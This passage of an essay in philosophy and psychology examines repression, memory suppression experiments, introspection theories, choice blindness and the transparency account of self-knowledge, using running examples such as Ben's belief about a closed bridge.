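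Freud's 1915 paper offers some support for the simpler account. He observed that ideas connected with a repressed one can become conscious if they are distant enough from it, as if resistance depended on the distance. A partial match would produce that pattern, although Freud may have been thinking of distance in meaning. Elisabeth's example is also limited, because she learned to avoid the thought by having it once. Freud believed that some ideas had never been conscious, and nobody could learn to avoid those through relief in this way.

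### The think/no-think experiments

Michael Anderson and Collin Green (2001) tested whether turning away from a memory makes it harder to recall. (This isn't the Anderson who developed ACT-R.) *A multiverse analysis of early attempts to replicate memory suppression* (Wessel, Albers and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. People first learned pairs of words, such as "tattoo" with "uncle" and "braid" with "doll". They then saw some of the first words again, up to 16 times each. For some, such as "tattoo", they had to say the second word as quickly as possible. For others, such as "braid", they had to keep the second word out of mind in any way they could. A third set of pairs didn't appear in this phase and served as a baseline.

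Finally, people tried to recall all the words, regardless of their earlier instructions. They recalled fewer of the words they had kept out of mind than of the baseline words, and the difference was larger for words they had kept out of mind more often.

People could fail to recall "doll" even if their memory of it hadn't changed. They might have avoided the word by thinking of hair whenever they saw "braid", and "braid" would then remind them of hair. Anderson and Green therefore also tested people with new cues, such as "toy". They found about as much forgetting with these cues and concluded that people had inhibited the memory itself. In 2012, Anderson and a colleague pooled 32 articles and their own laboratory's data and found that recall was 8 percentage points below baseline with the original cues and 6 points below with new ones.

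The largest meta-analysis so far, *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025), covers 500 effects from 120 studies. The difference was about 6 points with the original cues and 5 to 6 with new ones. Relative to how much people's scores vary, this effect is small to moderate (*d* of roughly 0.20 to 0.40). It was larger for memories from people's own lives than for words or pictures, but it varied a lot between studies.

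Other researchers have repeatedly failed to find the effect. Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues, in *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*, reported three early experiments that didn't replicate it. Wessel also tried to replicate it in 2001 and 2002, using Anderson and Green's instructions in Dutch, and left the results unpublished for years. When Wessel and colleagues analyzed four old data sets in every reasonable way they could think of, the effect with the original cues often depended on the choice of analysis, and it mostly didn't appear with new cues.

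Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023), in *Suppression-induced forgetting*, registered their plan in advance and tested 150 people over video calls. With the original cues, people recalled 78.6% of the words they had avoided and 79.1% of the baseline words (*d* = 0.03). With new cues, they recalled 72.8% and 73.9% (*d* = 0.06). The method did detect the benefit of practice, since people recalled 97.8% of the words they had practiced saying. In the most recent study, *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up*, Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026) tested 80 people in a laboratory. The participants recalled 87% of the avoided words and 89% of the baseline words, a difference that was just significant by one statistical test and unsupported by another. They also weren't reliably slower to recall the avoided words.

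Some of the failures may be due to people who didn't follow the instructions. *Task compliance predicts suppression-induced forgetting in a large sample* reports clear forgetting with both kinds of cue in roughly 500 people, and that compliance predicted forgetting. But Wiechert and colleagues still found no effect when they looked only at the 63 people who said they had complied perfectly. They also note that in other areas of psychology, meta-analyses have tended to give effects about three times as large as preregistered replications do. If that were true here, the real effect would be around 0.07 to 0.13, small enough for their study to have missed it. In May 2026, Kevin van Schie presented a replication across several laboratories at the APS symposium *Forgetting By Design*, whose organizers described memory suppression as real but "context-sensitive", which seems a fair description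 of the evidence so far.

### What these experiments could show about repression

Anderson and Green offered their result as "a viable model for repression". At best, it supports one part of Freud's account, that a memory can become harder to recall if people keep turning away from it. *Feel Less, Remember Less* (Varma and Anderson, 2026) comes closer to the example of Elisabeth. Its participants stopped the feelings that reminders of bad memories brought up, which lowered their distress and made the memories harder to recall later, but they too were doing this on purpose.

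Even this part of the account has problems. *Intentional Forgetting Needs Intentional Remembering* (2024) found forgetting only when the experiment also included words that people had to recall, and concluded that interference from those words caused it. If so, trying to keep the other words out of mind may have done very little. In other experiments, psychologists asked people not to think of something, such as a white bear. According to *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, earlier meta-analyses consistently found that the thought came back more often afterward. Daniel Wegner explained this by proposing that part of the mind keeps checking for the unwanted thought, which keeps the thought ready to return. His proposal resembles Sartre's point that a censor has to keep track of what it censors, except that Wegner's checker only has to notice a match for the unwanted thought.

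Repression also requires the hidden idea to keep affecting the person, as Elisabeth's supposedly affected her legs. People usually categorize a word faster if they have studied it recently, but *The impact of retrieval suppression on conceptual implicit memory* found that they lost this advantage for words they had kept out of mind. If that result is right, keeping a word out of mind weakens its hidden influence as well as conscious recall, which is closer to ordinary forgetting than to repression as Freud described it.

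Most importantly, these experiments don't test whether repression requires a censor. In recent versions, the first word of each pair appears in green if people should think of the second word and in red if they should avoid thinking of it. So the experimenter chooses which memories to keep out, and the participants know they are trying to keep them out. To test for a censor, an experimenter would have to let people's own distress determine what they avoid, and then see whether they also avoid reminders they haven't yet understood.

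## Whether people detect their attitudes or infer them

If Ben's spouse phones while he is at the barrier and asks whether he believes the bridge is closed, he can answer at once, "Yes, I believe it is." To answer this way, he has to remember the email and also have some idea of what a belief is. A toddler can know that the cookies are in the jar before she has that idea.

Ben seems to make that self-ascription without effort, but he takes until Friday to conclude that he must still think of the bridge as open. A theory of how people know their own beliefs should explain both.

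### A mechanism that copies beliefs

David Armstrong, in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), compared introspection to perception. He thought one part of the brain scans another, much as you can sense that your knees are bent without looking. The scanning is separate from what it scans, so it can miss things or get them wrong. Armstrong later described a long-distance truck driver who "comes to" and realizes he has been driving for miles without being aware of it. The driver must have seen the road, or he would have crashed. Armstrong thought the driver had lacked awareness of his own seeing.

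Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich worked out a simple design for such a scanner in *Mindreading* (2003). When Ben's spouse asks her question, it would work like this:

1. Ben has a stored representation, "the bridge is closed".
2. The mechanism copies it.
3. It adds "I believe that" to the front of the copy.
4. It puts the result, "I believe that the bridge is closed", back among Ben's beliefs, where he can use it to answer.

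The mechanism would process a belief about zebras in the same way, so it doesn't need to understand bridges, and it isn't an inner agent. But something has to limit when it runs, because its output is another belief. If it ran on every belief, it would next produce "I believe that I believe that the bridge is closed" and never stop. A question from someone else could be one trigger.

The design also requires a sentence to copy and put after "I believe that". If Ben's belief is only a pattern of dispositions, as Schwitzgebel thinks, there is no such sentence.

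If Juliet's automatic reaction to her Black students is an association, it isn't in a form that Nichols and Stich's mechanism can copy, so she will have to learn about her bias the way anyone else would. If it is an unconscious belief, as Mandelbaum argues, the mechanism should be able to copy it, and we need to know why it doesn't. Ben's conclusion on Friday probably didn't come from this mechanism either. He was explaining why he kept ending up at the river, and Nichols and Stich think that people use a different process to explain and predict behavior, including their own.

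### Shoemaker's self-blind man

Sidney Shoemaker objected that if we learn what we believe through a separate mechanism, someone could lack that mechanism, as some people lack sight. There could then be a rational person who understands what beliefs are but can learn about his own only by watching what he does. Shoemaker called such a person *self-blind* and argued that he couldn't exist.

Suppose that Ben is self-blind and is standing at the barrier:

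1. He believes that the bridge is closed.
2. He understands belief well enough to see that it would be absurd to say, "The bridge is closed, but I don't believe it is."
3. So when his spouse asks whether he believes that it's closed, he can see that he should say yes.
4. He also knows that it helps other people to know what he believes, so he will tell them when it's useful.
5. He will therefore behave just like someone who knows his own beliefs, and nothing he does will show that he is self-blind.

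Shoemaker concluded that Ben would not be missing anything. He thought that for a rational person who has the concept of belief, believing something and being able to know that one believes it are not two separate things linked by a mechanism.

Critics reply that Ben might only have found a workaround, like a color-blind driver who stops correctly at red lights by checking their position. But an optician could detect the driver's color blindness, while Shoemaker argues that no test could distinguish Ben from someone who detects his attitudes. Defenders of detection can still say that Ben's brain produces the answer differently, whether or not the difference ever shows in his behavior.

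Even if Shoemaker is right about Ben's belief, his argument doesn't extend to Juliet's bias. When she considers whether her Black students are less bright, she sincerely says no, and she learns nothing about her reaction from that answer. She is self-blind about it in Shoemaker's sense, and someone like her seems possible.

### Thoughts about thoughts

According to David Rosenthal's *higher-order thought* theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has, at about the same time, a thought that they are in it, and this thought doesn't seem to them to come from observation or inference. Ben's memory of the email might become active at the river and make him brake. On this theory, the memory is conscious only if he also thinks something like "I am thinking that the bridge is closed".

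If the second thought also had to be conscious, it would need a third, which would need a fourth, and so on. Rosenthal avoids this regress by holding that the second thought is usually unconscious. It becomes conscious only if Ben has a further thought about it, for instance when he wonders on the way home how he could believe the bridge is closed and still have driven there.

The theory requires a mechanism that produces thoughts about other thoughts, but not an inner agent who watches them. It allows the mechanism to copy beliefs, as Nichols and Stich suggest, or to make inferences, provided that Ben doesn't notice himself making them. Some critics object that babies and animals seem to feel pain consciously without thinking about their own minds. Rosenthal replies that the thoughts the theory requires can be very simple.

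On this account, Juliet's reaction can affect her grading for years while she has no thought about it. If a psychologist shows her a test score and she concludes that she is biased, she has a thought about her reaction, but the reaction is still unconscious because she knows that she inferred it.

### Reading yourself as you read other people

Gilbert Ryle thought that we learn about ourselves much as we learn about others, but with more evidence, since we are always there to overhear ourselves, even when we talk silently. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist Daryl Bem developed a similar idea into a theory that people partly infer their attitudes from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. A man asked whether he likes brown bread may say that he must, because he's always eating it, and his wife could give the same answer for the same reason. Bem thought that the weaker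 a person's internal cues are, the closer they are to the position of an outside observer.

Peter Carruthers developed the most detailed version in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argues that people use the same mechanism to read their own minds and other people's. This mechanism receives whatever the global workspace broadcasts, which he thinks is limited to sights, sounds, feelings, mental images and inner speech. It therefore never receives beliefs or decisions themselves.

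At the barrier, Ben has a sinking feeling, his foot is on the brake, and the words "closed, of course" go through his head. If a passenger had groaned and said those words, Ben would instantly have concluded that the passenger believed the bridge was closed. Carruthers thinks that Ben interprets himself in the same way. The words alone aren't enough to show what he believes, because people also say things to themselves when they rehearse a joke or remember a song. At the barrier, Ben interprets himself too fast to notice, and it seems to him that he simply knows what he thinks, but on Friday he does it slowly enough to notice.

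This mechanism needs concepts such as belief and desire, so it is much more sophisticated than one that copies sentences. But it works from what Ben is already conscious of and what he knows about people. It has no secret information about the bridge, so it isn't the kind of second knower that a hidden subsystem would need.

Juliet has a better chance of discovering her bias on Carruthers's account than on the detection account. If she feels a moment of surprise when a Black student says something clever, she can interpret it as she would a colleague's raised eyebrows. If the bias never causes anything that she feels or notices, she can't find it by looking inward. The account also predicts that misleading cues will make people report attitudes they don't have, and that these reports will feel no different from true ones. Psychologists have tried to produce such errors.

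### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned the pair's position, and nearly everyone denied that it might have affected their choice when asked directly.

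In another study, people memorized pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring particular answers to mind later, such as "Tide" when they were asked to name a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of such answers, from 10% to 20%. But people almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers, and said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that they liked the box. People also blamed things that had made no difference. In a study where a power saw was running outside during a film, 55% of those who heard it said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, although it had no detectable effect.

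Nisbett and Wilson then had other people read about some of their experiments and guess what would influence the participants. The guesses closely resembled the participants' own explanations, including the mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had relied on common theories about what influences people, and that the participants hadn't used introspection.

The stockings study may not show that the shoppers didn't know how they had decided. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks repeat an argument from 1978 that position probably wasn't the immediate cause of the choice. The shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right. If a shopper compared each pair with the one before and preferred the new pair unless it was worse, she would choose the last one, because the pairs were identical. If she then said she had chosen on quality, she would be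 right about her own reasoning, though wrong that one pair was better. Newell and Shanks point out that someone who sees apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one hasn't been unconsciously influenced by its being Thursday. To show that the shoppers didn't know how they had decided, the interviewer would have had to ask whether they had compared the pairs one after another.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the study tested the wrong thing, because the causes of a decision are different from the process of deciding, and a person could introspect only the process. Nisbett and Wilson granted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also said their studies couldn't rule out that people would sometimes be accurate, for example if an experimenter had told them in advance to pay attention to their own thinking.

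Later evidence also counts against the comparison with outsiders. Newell and Shanks cite several studies in which people's own reports predicted their responses better than observers did.

People in the stocking study were wrong about why they preferred a pair, but not about which pair they preferred. The study is therefore relevant to Ben's explanation that he took the bridge because it's quickest, but it provides little evidence about how he knows that he believes the bridge is closed.

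### Choosing one face and defending another

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the 15 cases, he used a trick from card magic, with a hidden second card, to hand over the face the participant had not chosen.

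People noticed at the time in only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Even those who had unlimited time to choose between dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27%. Including everything participants said in interviews afterward raised the total for all groups to at most 26%. Participants readily explained choices they hadn't made, and independent raters found these explanations just as detailed, emotional and certain as their explanations of real choices.

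Some explanations referred to features that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had picked a blond woman might say that he liked her dark hair. He can't have found that reason by detecting why he chose her. Other explanations still fitted the original choice, as when someone shown an unsmiling woman praised her smile, so at least part of the real decision had sometimes survived. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) calls this effect *choice blindness* and presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

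Other researchers have found choice blindness too. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a computerized version of the experiment in Singapore in which people noticed 16.9% of the swaps at the time. Their preferences also shifted for a few minutes toward the faces they had supposedly chosen, but the shift didn't last for days or weeks.

That shift suggests a way to defend detection. A man who looks at the swapped photograph and says "I like her" may be correctly reporting a preference he now has. His mistake would be about the past. Carruthers could reply that the man first interpreted himself as liking her, because he was holding her picture, and came to like her as a result. The experiment doesn't show whether the liking or the interpretation came first.

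People may also be less blind to the swaps than they seem. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that participants were noticing swaps and keeping quiet. They had 41 people choose between color photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps. When the experimenters then revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs again, they identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned and rarely picked an unswapped pair.

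Ten of the 41 had said nothing during the experiment. Nine of these said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight admitted inventing reasons for the picture on the screen. Participants' pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they said anything. Grassi and colleagues interpret this widening as surprise.

Results differed when another 23 people chose between black-and-white faces. They later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils widened even for swaps they neither mentioned nor identified. Grassi and colleagues take this as more evidence that people noticed the swaps, but a specialized mechanism could also respond to a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it.

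Combining both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of the swaps they didn't report. This estimate depends heavily on the color photographs, and some participants may have worked out only afterward, from memory, which pictures had been wrong. The researchers accept that their results may not fully apply to the original card trick. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that the interviews had ruled out people being afraid to say something odd was going on. There is good evidence, then, that people sometimes give sincere reasons for a choice they never made, especially between strangers' faces, but the 13% figure probably understates how often they notice the swap.

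### How well people know how they chose

*People confabulate with high confidence* notes that other experiments have found that people have reasonably good access to what drives their decisions. The most thorough of these is probably *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people in the United States.

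In the first three studies, each person made 100 choices between two options that differed in nine features, such as two homes to rent. Afterward, they reported how much weight they had given each feature. Morris and colleagues then used a computer model to work out the weights from the choices.

To see how this is possible, suppose that there are only two features. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.4 and 1. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.2 will value the homes like this:

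A: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.715

B: 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5

They will choose A. Someone with the opposite weights will value A at 0.33 and B at 0.83, and choose B. We can learn little about a person's weights from one choice, but only some sets of weights fit a hundred choices well.

People don't always do all this arithmetic. They may look only at size, treat every feature they care about as equally important, or simplify the features' values. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of people combined all the features with graded weights, though earlier studies had assumed that everyone did. The team therefore fitted several methods to each person's choices and asked people which shortcuts they had used.

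Participants knew a great deal about their own weights. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that a person's reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with the model's estimates, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
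| The same, without people who used only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for outside observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| People who reported their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Random guessing would get the whole method right about 17% of the time. The second row matters because about half the people choosing homes used a single feature and could get a nearly perfect score just by naming it.

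The observers, who took part in the last two studies, each saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out that person's weights and method. Morris and colleagues paid the observers, but not the participants, for accuracy, so the observers had, if anything, more reason to try hard. They still did clearly worse. The participants were also 24% to 35% more likely than the observers to identify the right method.

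These results surprised people in the field. Morris and colleagues described the first two studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the furthest off, predicting 0.32 on average.

The participants might have been more accurate than the observers because they already knew things about themselves before the experiment, such as "I'd really hate a small home". Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or movies weren't more accurate about how they had chosen, and observers did no better when they resembled the participant in characteristics such as age and race. But the researchers accept that they haven't ruled it out. They suggest changing people's choices with subtle visual cues whose effects nobody would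 expect, and testing whether people can report the change.

The study also made introspection fairly easy. The experimenters told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, something Nisbett and Wilson had not tested. They also listed the features in a table, whereas a real kitchen might influence a tenant who never thinks of it as a separate feature. People may be less willing to notice what influences them when they are choosing between job applicants instead of apartments.

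These results are a problem for Bem's theory if it means that people have only their behavior to go on, since the observers saw all of that behavior. They are much less of a problem for Carruthers's theory, because a participant who keeps saying "that one's bigger" under her breath, and feels let down by every small living room, has plenty of evidence that the observer lacks. Morris and colleagues compare introspection to hearing a song in your head, and inference to working out that there must be one because you have been humming. Carruthers would agree that we can hear the song. He denies only that we have the same access to beliefs and decisions, and the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these two kinds of access.

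### Looking in the wrong direction

Participants' accuracy in these studies ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Neither questionnaires about how introspective they were nor a test of reasoning predicted who would do well. Morris and colleagues suggest that some people may have been paying more attention to their own thinking as they chose.

Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, develops this into a general hypothesis. In one experiment, people counting basketball passes often fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Morris proposes that people miss many of their own mental events for the same reason, and calls this *internal inattentional blindness*. In Dehaene's workspace theory, these events would be preconscious, so people could become aware of them by attending to them.

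People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who thinks murder is common may not realize that she has just thought of three murders from the news. Morris thinks she could learn to notice these examples coming to mind, but not how her memory produced them. He also doubts that anyone could become aware of processes such as the calculations behind depth perception.

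Many therapists already assume something like this. Cognitive-behavioral therapy teaches people to notice quick negative thoughts they had barely been aware of, and meditation teachers make similar promises. But Morris calls the evidence "suggestive at best", since clients could be mistaken about what they have discovered. In one experiment, people who had a guided interview about their experience were less prone to choice blindness. In another, people who got feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy in a visual task became better at judging their accuracy, and the improvement carried over to a memory task. They may have become more aware of their own mental processes, or just better at guessing when they were right. People might also become more aware of their automatic attitudes, since they can report some of them fairly accurately when an experimenter directs their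 attention to them.

The gorilla example may be less straightforward than it seems. The Transmitter's *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests* reports that most people who said they hadn't noticed a red line on a screen could still guess its color and location, so they may have been dimly aware of it. Morris allows for this, and says his hypothesis would survive if people are dimly aware of their mental events and then forget them.

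Observing one's own thinking is also harder than spotting the gorilla in the inattentional blindness experiment, because a step in a decision may take a tenth of a second and the person has to watch for it while still making the decision. People asked to describe their experience tend to offer theories and justifications instead, and they may avoid anything unflattering. In guided interviews, describing a single moment can take half an hour.

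If Morris is right, Ben could learn something by paying attention as he reaches the church. He might notice a faint image of the road ahead, or that his hands start to turn the wheel before he has thought anything. If a cached value is guiding him, he still couldn't find a reason for turning. And if he later said, "I noticed that I was picturing the bridge as open," we would need a way to tell whether he had noticed this or had worked it out from where he ended up.

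Morris proposes testing for this with the *mere exposure effect*, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. People usually deny that familiarity influenced them and credit some feature of the thing instead. An experimenter could train participants to attend to the feeling of familiarity and see whether their reports become more accurate. The hardest part would be showing that participants hadn't just learned the theory that people like what is familiar.

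## The difference between knowing about a belief and consciously holding it

When Ben's spouse phones to ask whether he believes the bridge is closed, he may be able to answer just by looking at the barrier, without detecting a belief or interpreting his own groans. Gareth Evans described this way of answering in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone asks whether you think there is going to be a third world war, Evans wrote, you must attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as if they had asked whether there will be one. For both questions, you think about things like armies and treaties rather than about yourself.

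Philosophers call this the *transparency* of belief, because you look through the belief to what it is about. In *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, Gertler (2011) thinks Evans's "must" is too strong, since you could also learn what you believe by remembering that you told a friend this morning you feared a war was coming. But most philosophers accept that the method generally works.

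### From the bridge to the belief

Alex Byrne, in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), treats the method as an inference:

The bridge is closed.

So I believe that the bridge is closed.

Inferring "I believe the bridge is closed" from "The bridge is closed" looks like a terrible argument, because bridges often close without Ben's knowing. Byrne's defense is that nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing it. If Ben reaches the conclusion this way, it must therefore be true, even if the bridge is open. Similarly, someone who trusts a fortune-teller can correctly conclude "I believe I'll meet a beautiful stranger", although there is no stranger. The method works only for one's own beliefs. If Ben inferred from the bridge's closure that his neighbor believes it is closed, he would often be wrong.

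Barnett, in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*, grants that the inference reliably gives true answers but denies that this justifies them. Byrne admits that he hasn't proved it gives knowledge. He thinks that people do learn their beliefs this way, and that we should assume it works unless someone finds a strong reason why it can't. Whichever of them is right, we can still ask what has to happen in Ben for him to answer:

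1. His spouse's question gets him thinking about the bridge.
2. He sees the barrier, or the question reminds him of the email.
3. He judges that the bridge is closed.
4. He understands what a belief is, so he can add "I believe that" to the front of his answer.

Ben would go through the first three steps even if his spouse had asked only about the bridge. The fourth requires the concept of belief, but no part of Ben has to inspect or detect the belief before he knows he has it. He starts from a fact about a bridge, whereas Nichols and Stich's mechanism starts from a stored representation. Byrne thinks this explains why we never meet anyone like Shoemaker's self-blind man, since a person who can reason and has the concept of belief needs no further mechanism that could be missing.

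Christopher Peacocke's account differs in the last step. *Peacocke on self-knowledge, consciousness, and concept-possession* gives his example of someone who is asked who they believe was prime minister in 1956. The person remembers that it was Dubcek, and so consciously judges that it was. That judgment can be their reason for saying "I believe it was Dubcek", much as a pain can be a reason for saying that you are in pain. On this account, Ben's reason for his answer is his conscious thought that the bridge is closed, not the closure itself. He still doesn't need an inner observer, because he only has to have the thought, not inspect it.

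Both accounts most easily explain how Ben knows what he currently judges to be true. Gertler argues that a person's judgment can differ from their standing belief, and that even when the two match, the person has to introspect to get from one to the other.

### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) explains transparency by what people are doing when they answer a question about their own beliefs. His *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004) separates theoretical questions about oneself from deliberative ones. You answer a theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering a state of mind you were already in, and a deliberative one, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding. Moran thinks people can treat "Do I believe the bridge is closed?" as deliberative and answer it by making up their minds about the bridge. He calls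 such an answer an *avowal*.

Byrne objects that people have usually made up their minds already. He knows that he believes Obama was born in Hawaii because he recalls that Obama was born there, not because he considers the evidence again. That seems right, and it fits Ben's case, since he doesn't weigh any evidence at the barrier.

Moran's idea still has some merit. He illustrates it with Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. Near the gaming tables, the gambler starts to think of his resolution as a fact about himself and wonders whether it is strong enough to hold him back. A friend could sensibly wonder about this, but the gambler can't rely on the resolution as he would on a locked door, because it lasts only as long as he keeps to it. If he is looking for evidence that he will keep to it, he is already wavering.

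Moran thinks something similar is true of belief. Ben's spouse can reason that the bridge is probably closed because Ben believes it is and he is usually right about such things. Ben can't use his own belief as extra evidence in this way, because if he needs more evidence, he doesn't quite believe it yet. So even when he answers from memory, he has to stand by what he remembers. If he recalled the email but thought the month was over, he wouldn't say he believes the bridge is closed.

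### What the method misses

Suppose Ben's spouse asks him again on Wednesday evening. He thinks of the email and the barrier and says, "Yes, I believe it's closed." His answer is true, but he has learned nothing about why he will drive there on Thursday. He answered by considering evidence about whether the bridge is closed, and his habit of turning left at the church isn't evidence about that. Juliet's sincere answer about her students leaves out her bias for the same reason.

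Gertler describes Nick, who grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck. He now knows this is a superstition, but whenever he spills salt he feels a sense of doom and has to drop a few grains over his shoulder. If he asks himself whether spilling salt brings bad luck, he will answer no and conclude that he doesn't believe it. He could learn more by picturing salt falling from a shaker and noticing his dread and his urge to reach for a pinch. He might then say, "I guess I still believe that spilling salt brings bad luck."

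Gertler counts Nick's superstition as a belief because it combines with his desires to guide what he does. In a self-destructive mood, for example, he might spill salt on purpose and skip the ritual. Tamar Gendler would presumably call the superstition an alief. If it is one, the transparency method didn't miss a belief, but it still missed the state that leads him to perform the ritual.

How much this matters depends on what we expect of a belief. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, imagines Daniel, a graduate student who passionately says that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as well-paid professionals. Yet he defers to doctors and engineers without thinking, and when he tries to be nice to a man clearing tables, he sounds condescending. If sincerely endorsing a claim is enough for believing it, Daniel can easily know that he believes in equal respect.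 If believing it also requires living accordingly, then to know whether he believes it, he has to find out how he treats people, which he can't do by thinking about what workers deserve.

Schwitzgebel's *Knowing Your Own Beliefs* (2011) counts a readiness to say "I believe it" as one of the dispositions that make up a belief. A person can have this disposition without having the others. So Daniel's answer is partly right, because he has some of the belief, but he may overestimate how much.

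### Accepting a belief on an analyst's word

People do sometimes learn about the attitudes that transparency misses. Moran describes a patient in therapy who feels that another child betrayed her or deprived her of something. Let's suppose the child was her brother. She knows about this attitude only from her analyst's interpretations and her own view of the evidence, which thoroughly convince her. But when she considers whether her brother betrayed her, she concludes that he didn't, or that she can't tell. She can say "I believe he betrayed me", but not "He betrayed me".

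Moran describes a similar patient, who accepts an analyst's interpretation that he feels resentment. Moran says the resentment isn't conscious yet and "There is still work to be done." More evidence wouldn't help, because the patient already believes the interpretation, and a more direct way of knowing wouldn't help either. Moran imagines someone who is aware of an attitude immediately, as you are aware of the position of your legs, but can't see any reason for it and wouldn't use it in thinking about anything. This person would be aware *of* the attitude without consciously holding it. If Moran is right, even a perfect version of Armstrong's inner scanner wouldn't make such a patient's attitude conscious.

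Moran compares conscious belief to playing the piano attentively. The attention changes the playing, whereas watching a tree doesn't change the tree. When a belief becomes conscious in this sense, the person can connect it with other beliefs, doubt it or give it up. People solving a problem often notice an assumption that was holding them back and immediately reject it, so they could hold it only while they weren't conscious of it.

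The patient's way of talking produces an odd sentence, "My brother didn't betray me, but I believe he did." Philosophers call such sentences Moore-paradoxical, after G. E. Moore. Gertler thinks they are harmless in a case like this if we read them carefully. The patient now judges that her brother didn't betray her, but she still has a standing belief that he did. Saying so may even help her overcome that belief. Someone could object that her calm judgment shows she no longer believes it, but Moran replies that we would need a reason to let that one piece of evidence outweigh the evidence from everything else she does.

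David Finkelstein has proposed a definition that fits the patient. *Finkelstein on the Distinction between Conscious and Unconscious Belief* (2010) describes his view that a belief is conscious if the person can express it simply by ascribing it to themselves, and unconscious if they can't. The patient might express her belief by "forgetting" her brother's birthday every year. But when she says "I believe that he betrayed me", she sounds like someone reading out a diagnosis. If she could say the same words as an accusation, her belief would be conscious.

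One difficulty is that this definition counts Ben's belief as conscious while he is absorbed in his film, because he could express it whenever someone asked. The article rejects Finkelstein's proposal and suggests instead that a belief is conscious if the person *has* ascribed it to themselves without using evidence about their behavior. This seems to make Ben's belief conscious too late, since he was surely conscious that the bridge was closed when he groaned, before he had thought about what he believed. It may also count the patient's belief as conscious too easily. If she takes the analyst's word and never considers her own behavior, her belief would seem to qualify. Finkelstein's proposal handles her case better, although we still need to know what makes a sentence express a belief and not just report it.

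None of this requires a second person inside the patient to hold the grudge. Her attitude could affect how she treats her brother without playing a part when she considers what he did, just as Ben's habit affects his driving but not his opinion of the bridge.

### Remembering, finding out and deciding

When people reflect on what they believe, they may recover a belief they already had, as Ben does when the bridge reminds him of the email. They may learn about an attitude as an outsider would, as Ben does on Friday when he concludes that he must still think of the bridge as open. Or they may form a new judgment, as Ben would if a colleague asked whether he believes the detour is safe in snow and he had never thought about it.

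A person who says "I believe" may consciously hold the belief or may only know about it as an outsider would, and may not notice which. Ben can check by leaving out "I believe that" and seeing whether he can still assert the rest. He can assert "The bridge is closed" and, after some thought, "The detour is safe in snow". He can't assert "The bridge is open", so he knows about that belief only as an outsider would.

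Recovered beliefs are harder to tell from new ones, because people can assert both. Gertler points out that if you look out of the window when someone asks whether you believe it is raining, your answer may be true only because you looked. She compares this to answering the question "Are your toes wiggling?" by trying to wiggle them. To find out what you already believed, you would have to use only the evidence you had when you were asked. Gertler thinks this amounts to looking inward. It is like telling a friend in a restaurant whether you can recognize the person behind you in the mirror, where you think about the person but mustn't turn around.

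Byrne replies that he never meant the method to reveal what someone believed before using it. That answers the objection, but it means that transparency alone can't show whether the person already held the belief.

Using only old evidence doesn't solve the problem either. Gertler imagines Lucy, who has believed for years that she will marry her partner, Schroeder. Someone asks about her future when she happens to be worried about money. She thinks of Schroeder's poor prospects as a pianist and says, "I doubt we'll ever marry." She has learned nothing new, and most of what she knows still suggests that they will marry. The example is loosely based on research by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft (1993), who argued that people explaining their feelings about a partner tend to give the reasons that are easiest to put into words. Their attitudes often then shift toward those reasons. So Lucy may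 have come to believe her answer only as she gave it.

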